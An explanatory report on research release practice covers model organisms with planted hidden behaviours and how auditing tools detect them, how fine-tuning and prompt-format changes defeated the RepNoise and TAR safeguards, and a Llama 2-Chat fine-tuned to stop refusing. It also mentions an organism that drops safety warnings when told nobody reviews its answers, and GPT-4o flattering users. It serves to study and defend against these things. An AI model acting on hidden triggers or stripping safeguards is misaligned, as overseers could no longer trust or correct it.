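AuditBench suggests that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools find it, but this may only be because some training methods produced a stronger behaviour, which is easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the training method from that of the behaviour's strength by making organisms that show the same behaviour about equally often.

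They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They trained one group of models to treat eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another to favour Italian food, and a third to mention submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. This training took place after the base model was complete and used chat transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO. They ran each kind with the relevant data alone and with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, which makes six methods.

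The seventh method was meant to be more realistic, because it introduces the behaviour during normal training instead of adding it afterwards. Since OLMo's training data is public, the team could rerun the model's original DPO stage with part of the data altered to favour the new behaviour. With some repeated runs and extra datasets, this produced 61 organisms.

They also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Each student started as a clean base model from a different family than its teacher, so Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers and vice versa. Some teachers showed the behaviour only because they were prompted to. The team excluded one incoherent student.

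#### Matching the strength of the behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each organism showed its behaviour in response to trigger prompts. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. On fresh test prompts, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the organism made with the realistic method. The researchers matched each student to its teacher in the same way.

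They also measured leakage, the share of answers that show the behaviour when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Leakage averaged 0.14% for the trained organisms and never exceeded 1.0%. For students it averaged 0.24%, with a maximum of 3.2%. Finally, they checked whether a language model could guess the behaviour from ordinary outputs alone. It mostly couldn't, except with OLMo models trained on documents about submarines. The main results exclude those models, the corresponding Gemma models, and the students of both.

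#### Four ways of looking inside

The team tested four interpretability methods, mostly by comparing an organism's activations with those of its base model:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which did not know the planted behaviour, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers.
- For steering, they added the average difference in activations to the organism while it answered unrelated prompts. A language model guessed the behaviour from the steered and unsteered answers, and a judge rated the guess from 1 to 5.
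- With the logit lens, they turned the same difference into a ranking of words and added up the probabilities of relevant words, such as "submarine", among the top 100.
- They did the same with the Jacobian lens, fitted to the base model.

They tried sparse autoencoders too, but got too little signal to include them in the main results.

#### Results

| Organisms | Activation-oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
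| Trained organisms, average | 41.1% |
| Organisms from the realistic method | 10.8% |
| Students of trained organisms, average | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Students show the behaviour about as often as their teachers, yet the oracle identified it less than half as often in students as in trained organisms. Leakage can't explain the gap, since the students leaked slightly more, which should have made the behaviour easier to identify. The team suggests that training data written to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the activations. Students are trained only on their teachers' ordinary answers, so they would not pick up that style. The experiments don't test this directly.

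No training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models to interpret, although models trained with the realistic method were almost always among the hardest for oracles and steering. The ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the base model. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Retraining the submarine organisms on newly generated data made them harder to interpret, even though they showed the behaviour at the same rate. But shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the cake organisms, the only ones the team had the resources to test this way, which suggests that the gaps between methods aren't just noise.

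The models in the *Lottery* study have only about a billion parameters, their behaviours are harmless, and every student comes from a different model family than its teacher. Larger models that deceive their users could behave differently. However, AuditBench found large differences between training methods in a 70-billion-parameter model with more worrying behaviours. Unlike the *Lottery* study, AuditBench did not match the strength of the behaviour, so each study addresses the other's main weakness.

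### What one checkpoint can support

Suppose researchers test a new auditing tool on a single document-trained organism and report that it finds the planted behaviour in 60% of attempts. If they release the organism, readers can reproduce the 60% but can't tell whether the tool detects planted behaviours in general or only the traces that this kind of training leaves. The tool might succeed in only 10% of attempts on an organism that shows the same behaviour equally often but was made by another method.

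One checkpoint is enough to support some claims, such as that a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice can give harmful answers on other subjects. But a paper about a tool needs several organisms, made in different ways and matched for how often they misbehave. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students of DPO-trained teachers, because these students are at least as hard to interpret as organisms from the realistic method and much cheaper to make.

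Researchers who can train only one model organism should release the full recipe so that others can make variants. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto (2026)*, for example, reran AuditBench's two training stages on four of its behaviours instead of relying on the finished checkpoints.

### What to release with a model organism

| Item | What to include | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
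| Untouched base model | Name and revision | Many tools work best by comparing the organism with its base |
| Organism | A separate adapter for each training stage | Readers can see which stage produced the behaviour and which the concealment |
| Training data | All documents, transcripts and preference pairs, in an encrypted archive | Others can make variants, and crawlers won't pick up the text |
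| Controls | A model trained in the same way without the cause of the behaviour | Harmless fine-tuning can also raise the score |
| Behaviour rate | Share of answers to trigger prompts, for organism and base, with prompts and scoring rules | A tool can't find a behaviour that is barely there |
| Leakage rate | Share of unrelated answers that show the behaviour or repeat training text | A tool may succeed by finding the leak |
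| Prompt format | Chat template and system prompt | The organism may behave differently without them |
| General abilities | Scores before and after training | Side damage can look like part of the behaviour |
| Label | A plain statement that researchers planted the behaviour | Users may otherwise take it for a natural flaw or use the model unawares |

The two kinds of leakage in the table need separate measurements. A model organism that mentions submarines only in military conversations may still recite fragments of its training documents, and counting mentions of submarines in other conversations would miss most of those fragments.

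A good control differs from the organism in one respect. Kane and colleagues trained five organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt says nobody will review the answers. With that prompt, one of them stops warning users about obvious dangers. Its control gives these warnings whatever the system prompt says. If a tool reports a hidden behaviour in both models, it is responding to the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour.

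The label should be on the hub page and in the files themselves, because people copy adapters to other repositories without the page. Besides the risk that someone misuses a harmful fine-tune, anyone who trains on an organism's outputs may plant the behaviour in a new model without knowing it. In the *Lottery* study, students acquired their teachers' behaviour from ordinary-looking answers, even across model families. Published transcripts therefore need the label too. The label doesn't have to spoil a blind audit, since researchers can state on the page that the model has a planted behaviour and describe it in a separate file.

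## Releasing models edited to be safer

A safeguard edit is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, remove its harmful capabilities, or make them harder to relearn. Researchers who publish one usually claim that the edited model is safer than the original and about as useful. Some also claim that the safeguard is durable, meaning that people who download the weights can't easily remove it. Two prominent durability claims from 2024 looked much weaker after a second team tested the released files.

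### What each safeguard is supposed to do

Companies that keep their weights private can monitor users and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Those protections don't come with a downloaded model, so an open-weight model depends on safeguards in the weights.

| Safeguard | What developers do | What they claim | What a reader needs to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Train the model to decline harmful requests | It declines them | Chat access |
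| Unlearning | Train the model to do badly on a harmful topic | It no longer has the knowledge | Weights, because the knowledge may only be hidden |
| Circuit breaking | Redirect the activations that harmful requests produce | Harmful requests no longer get usable answers | Chat access for the answers, weights for the activations |
| Tamper-resistant training | Simulate attacks during training and train against them | The safeguard survives further training | Weights |
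| Data filtering | Remove texts on the topic before training | The model never learned it | Weights, and a model trained on the unfiltered texts |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit breaking as training adapters at several layers to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and make activations on harmful text perpendicular to their old values. If a harmful request used to produce the activation (3, 4), the edited model might produce (−4, 3). A probe with weights (3, 4) would score the old activation 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 and the new one 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. A score of zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a probe fitted to the new activations might still find it.

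Testing whether a safeguard is durable requires changing the model's weights. A chat user can't change them, and a customer of a fine-tuning API can change them only in ways the provider allows. A reader could retrain the model from the paper's recipe and attack the copy, but if the safeguard then failed, the authors could reasonably attribute the failure to the retraining. The fairest test therefore uses the checkpoint that produced the published results.

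### RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues from Princeton and Google ran this test on two defences, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They chose these defences because the developers had stated which attacks each was meant to withstand and what would count as failure.

RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, trains a model to minimise

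L_retain − αL_forget + βL_noise.

The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, the second makes it worse at predicting harmful answers, and the third pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, starts from a model that has already unlearned a topic. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then look for weights θ that minimise

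λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over many such attacks. For unlearned knowledge, L_TR is low when the attacked model still spreads its probability over many possible next words in texts on the topic. The second term preserves ordinary abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to θ, so they can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. This approximation avoids tracing the effect of a change in θ through every step of the attack.

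They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge related to dangerous work without asking for anything dangerous. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claims resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, tested against 28 attacks. Another version of the paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, tested against up to 26 attacks, so a release should state which version of a claim the checkpoint is meant to support.

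Both teams had released checkpoints and code. Qi and colleagues used the public RepNoise checkpoint, built on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and two successive TAR checkpoints for biology, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also consulted both teams to make sure they had implemented the methods correctly.

#### Repeating the same attacks

The original RepNoise evaluation involved no randomness. The attack used its training examples in a fixed order, and the model always chose its most probable next word. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result under these conditions. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

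TAR had the same weakness. The second TAR checkpoint scored about 25% on the biology questions before any attack. The TAR paper reported that two of the three attacks Qi and colleagues later repeated had failed completely and that the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The reported results all fell within the range of these runs, but the highest accuracy exceeded 60% for every attack, compared with 71% for the original Llama model.

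A single run, even honestly reported, can therefore support the wrong conclusion, because an attacker can try again and keep the best outcome. An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Averaging over different attacks can also hide a failure. Of TAR's 28 attacks, 20 were variations on one method with one dataset, while the two that most clearly defeated the safeguard made up only 2/28 of the average. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be just 27.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the two failures themselves but did not emphasise them in their claims.

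Even released code that appears to vary the random seed may not do so. TAR's code turned on data shuffling, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could restore the original order or replace the user's seed. Someone who ran it with five different seeds might have repeated the same run five times and concluded that the result was stable.

#### Changing the training code

Each defence came with its own attack code. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used training library from Hugging Face, the attacks became more reliable. RepNoise then gave no visible protection compared with the unmodified Llama-2 model.

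One reason may be an error in the RepNoise code, which trained the attacked model to predict every token, including the question and the padding (filler tokens that make all examples equally long). This probably weakened the attack and so made the defence look stronger than it was. Authors can easily miss such a bug because they have more incentive to look for errors when their defence fails.

Another problem was that 75.3% of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. It isn't clear whether this overlap favours the defence or the attack, since the data for both included those questions. Qi and colleagues therefore built separate sets of 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

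#### Changing the prompt format

The first TAR checkpoint seemed to have lost its biology knowledge before any attack, with an accuracy of 24%. The standard WMDP test gives the model a plain question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama-3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o and human readers extract the answer from the full reply, accuracy rose above 45% without any change to the weights. Adding only the beginning-of-text token raised it to 39.8%. The same kind of token determined whether a ROME edit ruined a model.

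The TAR team then released a second checkpoint. They had found many biology texts in the data meant to preserve the model's other skills, so the first model had been learning and unlearning biology at once. The second checkpoint stayed near 25% in every format tested, but it had other problems.

| Test | Original Llama | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, standard format | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
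| WMDP biology, start marker added | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The second checkpoint answered "What is microbiology?" with a string of unrelated words and code fragments. Both checkpoints also answered harmful requests more often than the original did, perhaps because the new training had weakened the refusals Meta had built in. A reader who saw only the WMDP and MMLU rows would think that TAR had removed dangerous knowledge while lowering the general knowledge score by about ten points.

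#### Hidden or removed

Qi and colleagues propose a simple test of unlearning. If a model has truly lost some knowledge, further training on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. Both defences failed this test, which suggests they had made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Authors should therefore be careful with the word "unlearned" and report what they measured, such as near-chance accuracy in a particular format.

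The results concern two methods and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues also accept that such defences may make attacks harder, or protect against users who weaken a safeguard by accident. They compare a good durability claim to a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though the safe can still be broken into. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that newer defences still gave only partial protection against attackers with access to the weights, or made the model less useful.

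### Circuit breaking and garbled answers

Wertheizer and colleagues also compared their own defence with circuit breaking, and found that circuit-broken models lost little on one measure of usefulness but did badly on another. The first was MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The second was the share of incoherent answers to harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. Circuit breaking lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score by only 0.18, but 77.1% of the model's OR-Bench answers were incoherent. For Mistral, the score fell by just 0.01, but 22.1% of answers were incoherent.

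The usual measure of excessive caution, the refusal rate on OR-Bench, would have made the edited model look even better. It fell by 48.6 percentage points on Llama-3, which normally counts as an improvement, but garbled text doesn't register as a refusal. The damage probably shows up on OR-Bench because its prompts resemble harmful ones, whereas MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests. TAR's trouble with harmless biology questions fits this pattern. Authors who release a safeguard edit should therefore test it on harmless requests close to the forbidden topic and publish the answers, because readers may not be able to tell from a score alone that the answers are nonsense.

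### Why a release needs both the checkpoint and the recipe

Measurements like these describe one set of weights. Suppose the public checkpoint of a defence scores above its base model on a conversation test, while a model retrained from the official recipe scores below the base model. Whether a reader concludes that the defence improves or worsens conversation would depend on which of the two they had. As with any retrained model, readers need both the checkpoint and the recipe to find out which one departs from the paper.

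The problems with RepNoise and TAR came to light through several kinds of files:

| File | Problem found with it |
|---|---|
| RepNoise checkpoint | The defence failed in some of five repeated runs |
| RepNoise code | The simulated attacker trained on padding |
| RepNoise data | Most test questions were also in the training data |
| First TAR checkpoint | Another prompt format revealed the "forgotten" knowledge |
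| TAR training data | Biology texts were among the texts meant to preserve other skills |
| TAR code | A later step could cancel the shuffling |

With only the weights of the first TAR checkpoint, outsiders could discover that the model retained biology knowledge, but not why. The training data supplied a likely explanation, and the team corrected the data. If the team had published only the recipe and then quietly fixed the data, nobody could have tested the model that the original claims were about. Because both checkpoints stayed online, Qi and colleagues could also show that the correction had solved one problem and made another worse.

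### Deep Ignorance

The safeguards described above try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, instead tried to prevent the model from learning it. In August 2025 they released a suite of 6.9-billion-parameter models, some trained on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons.

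The filter has up to two stages. The first checks each document for terms on a blocklist, which the team compiled with a language model from the WMDP project's biology texts (available only to registered users). Most documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept. The strong version of the filter discards the rest, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak version sends those documents to a small classifier meant to keep the harmless ones. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

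The team trained every model on 550 billion tokens and gave the filtered models some texts twice to make up for what the filter had removed. The unfiltered model has the same architecture and amount of training, so it is a good control.

O'Brien and colleagues had to revise WMDP before it could measure the difference. A model that knows no biology can score 46% on the biology questions, well above chance, by always choosing the longest answer. The team made one version with 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. Another version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the team checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

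| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter throughout | Strong filter, then weak filter in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, hard-to-guess questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the second biology test, the filtered models score close to what guessing would give. Their main advantage is durability. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology texts, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards the team compared them with. They also passed the test of real unlearning that RepNoise and TAR had failed, because fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking.

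A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the team tried. They also point out that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The models are weak for their size, and the multiple-choice questions measure only related knowledge. It is still unknown how well filtering would protect a much more capable model.

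#### What the team released and why

The release has 18 models, including the unfiltered control, models trained with filters of several strengths, and versions with circuit breaking added. Most come with intermediate checkpoints. The team also published its training mixture and the code for filtering and evaluation. For two of the models, the team mixed deliberately false biology into the training data and found no convincing benefit. Other researchers can study why this failed without paying to train the models again.

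In their statement on impact and risk, O'Brien and colleagues say they expect the effects to be mainly positive because the work covers only proxy knowledge, the data and benchmarks already existed or derive from existing ones, the paper introduces no new attacks, and the models are less capable than other open-weight models. "In an abundance of caution", they withheld what they call their dataset of filtered pretraining data. They most likely mean the documents that the filter removed, since the training mixture is public.

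The fourth reason matters most for the unfiltered model, which has no safeguard. A better public model already offers an attacker everything the unfiltered model does, and without the unfiltered model nobody could check that filtering made the difference. A company with a much stronger model couldn't use the same argument to justify releasing an unfiltered version. It could instead publish the filtering code and a smaller pair of models, but readers then couldn't check the result for the large model themselves.

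### Whether releasing a defence helps attackers

People who download a defended model can practise breaking it. They may find a method that works on other models with the same defence, and papers like the one by Qi and colleagues could save them some effort.

A safeguard for open-weight models has to withstand attackers who can access the weights, as they can once a developer publicly releases a model with that safeguard. Keeping the research checkpoint private would mostly delay independent testing until after that release, when nobody can recall the copies. Defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, are a discouraging precedent. Qi and colleagues note that after a decade of research, others still regularly break defences published at leading conferences, sometimes with only minor changes to the attack.

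An untested defence can itself do harm. Qi and colleagues warn that a flawed evaluation gives a false sense of security to the people who decide whether to deploy a model or how to regulate it. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers may be legally liable if others can easily adapt their models to cause serious harm. A company might well cite a durable safeguard as evidence that it took reasonable care. If the published result depended on one lucky run, the company could release a model it would otherwise have kept private.

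The objection is stronger when testers find a working attack on a capable model that is already in wide use. They can still report which claim failed and by how much, and give the exact settings only to the developers. Withholding the settings for attacks on RepNoise and TAR would have prevented little harm, because people could already download the original Llama models and remove their refusals with a few steps of fine-tuning.

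## Deciding what to withhold

Researchers can usually decide separately whether to release each file associated with a paper. A paper on a model organism, for example, may come with weights, training data, prompts and transcripts. For each file, researchers need to estimate how much it would help someone who wants to cause harm, and work out which of the paper's claims readers couldn't check without it.

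### What researchers hold back

| Item | Usual reason for withholding it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with refusals removed | Anyone could get harmful answers from the model | A version of Llama 2-Chat from 2023 |
| Harmful training data | Others could train the same behaviour into a stronger model | The data used to train that version |
| Exact prompts | Others could try them on models in public use | The same team's 783 test prompts, offered on request |
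| Hazardous-knowledge corpora | The collection saves an attacker the work of finding the texts | The biology papers behind the WMDP benchmark |
| Closed-model weights and activations | The company keeps them from everyone | Claude's, in Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens |

When a model is closed, the company has already decided whether to release its weights and activations. The authors can still choose whether to release the other items in the table.

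### The Llama 2-Chat decision

In 2023, a research team fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat until it almost never refused a harmful request. They wanted to show policymakers and developers that safety training does not prevent misuse once a model's weights are public. Before publishing, they considered the risks that someone might misuse their model directly or repeat the work and misuse the result.

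To prevent direct misuse, the team gave the weights to nobody outside the group, even privately, and took precautions against theft. It reasoned that the harm from a leak would depend on which comparable models were already public. Others had already released versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any task, including malicious ones. The team tested these and found they refused slightly more often than its own model but still complied with most harmful prompts. Given these public models and its precautions, the team judged the risk of direct misuse to be low.

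The team withheld the training data and the exact method to make replication harder. It published the basic concept, the cost and the results, which it considered enough to make the point convincingly. The team acknowledged that even this might inspire others to try.

Readers lost little by not having the weights. The main claim was that someone can remove a model's refusals without making it less capable, and one example is enough to establish that. Other groups had also already supported the claim with similar results on smaller models. However, readers had to trust the team's exact refusal rates, because nobody else could rerun the tests on the same checkpoint.

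The decision would matter much less today. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Another such version of a 2023 model would add almost nothing, so authors who withhold a file should plan to reconsider later.

### The WMDP biology papers

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had to decide twice what to release with *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the benchmark used to test unlearning in the previous section. The first decision was about the questions. They thought a dataset of truly sensitive information would help attackers, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it.

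Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. The team also worked with outside lawyers to check that publication complied with US export controls, then made the questions public.

The team also had to decide whether to release the texts that researchers use to make a model unlearn a subject. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the PubMed papers they had used to write the questions. PubMed is a public index of biomedical research, so a determined reader could already find many of these papers, and releasing the collection would mainly reveal which ones matter. The team publicly released its comparison texts on general biology but restricted access to the hazardous collection.

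SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offers the collection of biology papers through a registration form. Applicants give their name, email address and affiliations, list every collaborator who may have access, and agree not to pass the papers on to anyone else without permission. Academic researchers also name their principal investigator. On Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection lists the biology papers as a separate dataset with about 24,500 entries, which makes it possible to set different access terms for them.

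Some researchers have made their own texts instead. *RepSelect* (2026) starts from 189 of the public biology questions and uses GPT-4.1 to write 20 simple sentences about each. The researchers kept three per question, or 567 in all, and published them with their code. They found that unlearning with such short texts did much less damage to the model's other abilities. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) includes 20,000 synthetic biosecurity examples written by GPT-4o-mini among its comparisons.

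These substitutes let people do unlearning research without the restricted papers. The restriction still serves a purpose, because a sentence that restates a public question gives an attacker much less than a full research paper. The main drawback for researchers is that results become harder to compare. If two teams use different texts for unlearning, one may score better because of its texts rather than its method.

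Even the official collection doesn't cover everything in the WMDP benchmark. *SHRED* (2026) reports that for 92.9% of the biology questions, at least one long word from the correct answer appears in the collection, but many of these matches are coincidences. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of WMDP questions depends on knowledge from elsewhere. A model could therefore forget every paper in the collection and still answer some of the questions.

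### The NeurIPS safeguards item

Item 11 of the NeurIPS checklist covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The guidelines suggest usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters, but note that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and ask authors for "a best faith effort". NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* also recommends controlled use for high-risk models, and says licences should state the intended use and limitations of a model or dataset.

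Authors can answer the item without describing any safeguards. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), who present a new unlearning method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, answer "N/A" and explain, "We do not release any models." Under the instructions printed with their checklist, "no" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) also answer "N/A" in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, a theoretical paper about privacy, because it releases nothing that anyone could misuse.

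Tran and colleagues trained no model, so they had no weights to withhold, but Singh and colleagues modified several models and claim that the forgetting is almost irreversible. They released their code and a dataset of obscure facts, so readers can make a similar model and attack that. As with RepNoise and TAR, though, the fairest test is to attack the original checkpoint. Releasing a small model that has forgotten some obscure facts would carry very little risk, so withholding it makes the claim harder to check and hardly makes anyone safer.

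In the NeurIPS checklist's item on safeguards, "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risks. Withholding the weights doesn't guarantee this. The item covers only data and models, so a paper could truthfully state that it releases no harmful model and still explain in detail how to train one. NeurIPS also requires every paper to offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results. To meet this requirement, authors who withhold a dangerous checkpoint might publish complete training instructions, which would let others make the same checkpoint. They can avoid this by giving limited access to the model instead, which NeurIPS accepts for closed models.

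### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the additional harm it makes possible. Suppose 200 people would misuse a model if they could download it. If the authors kept it private, 150 of those people would use a similar public model and 20 would rebuild the withheld one from the paper. Withholding the weights would therefore stop only 30 people.

If the authors also withhold the training data and settings, perhaps only 2 of those 20 will manage to rebuild the model, so the two measures together stop 48 people. The effect of withholding weights therefore depends on what else the authors publish. If a fine-tune takes an afternoon on one rented GPU and the data and code are public, anyone with some experience can recreate the weights. Withholding them still hinders people who can run a model but can't train one.

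Nobody can count potential misusers like this in practice, but authors can check whether a public model claimed to be equivalent really is. The Llama 2-Chat team did this by running the public models on the same harmful prompts. A public model that refuses as rarely but is much less capable would not be equivalent.

Marginal risk can also mislead when many groups use it in turn. Suppose ten groups, one after another, each release a model that is 5% more useful for causing harm than the best public one. Each group can correctly claim that its release adds little, but the tenth model is 63% more useful for causing harm than the best one available before the first release (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Authors can guard against this by also comparing their model with what was public a year earlier, or by setting in advance a capability level above which they will not release a model.

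### The case for releasing by default

Outsiders find mistakes that authors miss. TAR's developers could easily have kept their first checkpoint private, citing the dangerous subject, and then no outsider could have found the biology knowledge it retained. Withholding everything related to a dangerous subject would prevent outsiders from checking the safety claims that matter most.

Public release also gives everyone the same access. When authors share files only with people they know, students outside well-connected laboratories can't check the work. Casper and colleagues mention the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

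Most models in interpretability and alignment papers add little to what anyone can already download. Withholding them is sure to hurt readers, and the benefit may be close to zero.

The argument that equivalents already exist is convincing for small models and harmless behaviours, which covers most of the model organisms described earlier. It doesn't apply to a model more capable than any comparable public one. The argument that release lets others check the results still applies to such a model, but a few independent testers with access could do much of that checking.

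### The case for caution

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Existing copies would still work even if OpenAI deleted its own.

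Authors who are unsure about a model can withhold it for six months and then release it, but they can't undo a release. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even when the expected harm from release is small, as long as the delay doesn't hinder readers much.

Base models also keep getting stronger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap in dangerous capability between versions with and without safeguards widens with size. This matters particularly for data and code, because people can apply a dataset or training script to next year's model, whereas the risk from a checkpoint stays tied to one model that soon becomes outdated. Authors who judge a dataset or script only by the small model they tested it on may therefore underestimate the risk.

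Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is evidence against dismissing misuse as speculative, but it is little help in judging the risk of releasing a language model trained to mention submarines.

Temporary withholding tends to become permanent, which is the main weakness of the cautious position. Researchers change jobs and lose files, and few have a reason to return to an old paper. They can reduce this problem by storing a complete copy of the release and setting a date to review the decision.

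### Partial release

Authors can publish the method without the weights. Anthropic did this with its auditing-game model, and the version others rebuilt differed from the original for unclear reasons. Publishing only the method is a good compromise when training is expensive, because few people will rebuild the model just to misuse it, but it offers much less protection for a cheap fine-tune.

The other option is to release the weights without the harmful data. Deep Ignorance, for example, released its models but withheld filtered pretraining data. Readers can then test how a model behaves but may not be able to find out which texts caused the behaviour. The weights can also reveal some of the withheld data, as happened with the AuditBench organisms. Authors should therefore sample many of the model's answers and search them for passages from the withheld texts before releasing the weights.

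Withholding a file is worthwhile only if people can't easily recover it from the released ones. Unlike an all-or-nothing decision, deciding file by file lets authors match each file to a claim. If the harmful data is relevant to only one minor claim, they can withhold it and state in the paper that readers can't check that claim.

### A decision procedure

The following four steps combine these arguments. Authors should go through them separately for each file they are unsure about.

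1. Establish what the base model can do. If it can't give meaningful help with serious harm, a modified version usually can't either, unless the new training data contains dangerous knowledge. For data and code, consider the strongest model that someone could use them on.
2. Look for public equivalents and test them on the same prompts. If they are as capable and refuse as rarely, withholding the weights will prevent little.
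3. Estimate what it would cost to rebuild the file from the paper and the rest of the release. If rebuilding is cheap, the authors must either withhold more or accept that they are only removing a convenience.
4. List the claims that a replicator couldn't test without the file. If there are none, even a small risk is enough reason to withhold it. If the paper's central claim is on the list, the authors should consider giving access to selected researchers before they decide to withhold the file from everyone.

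The table applies these steps to three models.

| | 1B model with a harmless quirk | Mid-sized model trained on harmful advice | Strong open-weight model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the base model can do | Very little that is dangerous | Some harmful tasks, though other public models can do them too | Possibly give real help with serious harm |
| Public equivalents | Many | Several, including released model organisms | Perhaps none when the base model is new |
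| Cost of rebuilding | Very low | Low with the data, moderate without it | Low if the paper includes the recipe |
| What a replicator loses without the weights | The exact model behind the interpretability results | The exact model, and any mechanism found in it | Little, if the claim is only that refusals can be removed |
| Decision | Release everything | Release the weights with a clear label, and the data in an encrypted archive | Withhold weights, data and settings; publish results |

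Releasing a one-billion-parameter model that mentions submarines in military conversations poses almost no risk. Withholding it could cause problems for readers, because someone who rebuilt the model from a description might get a different result from the same tool, as happened with the retrained submarine model organisms in the *Lottery* study.

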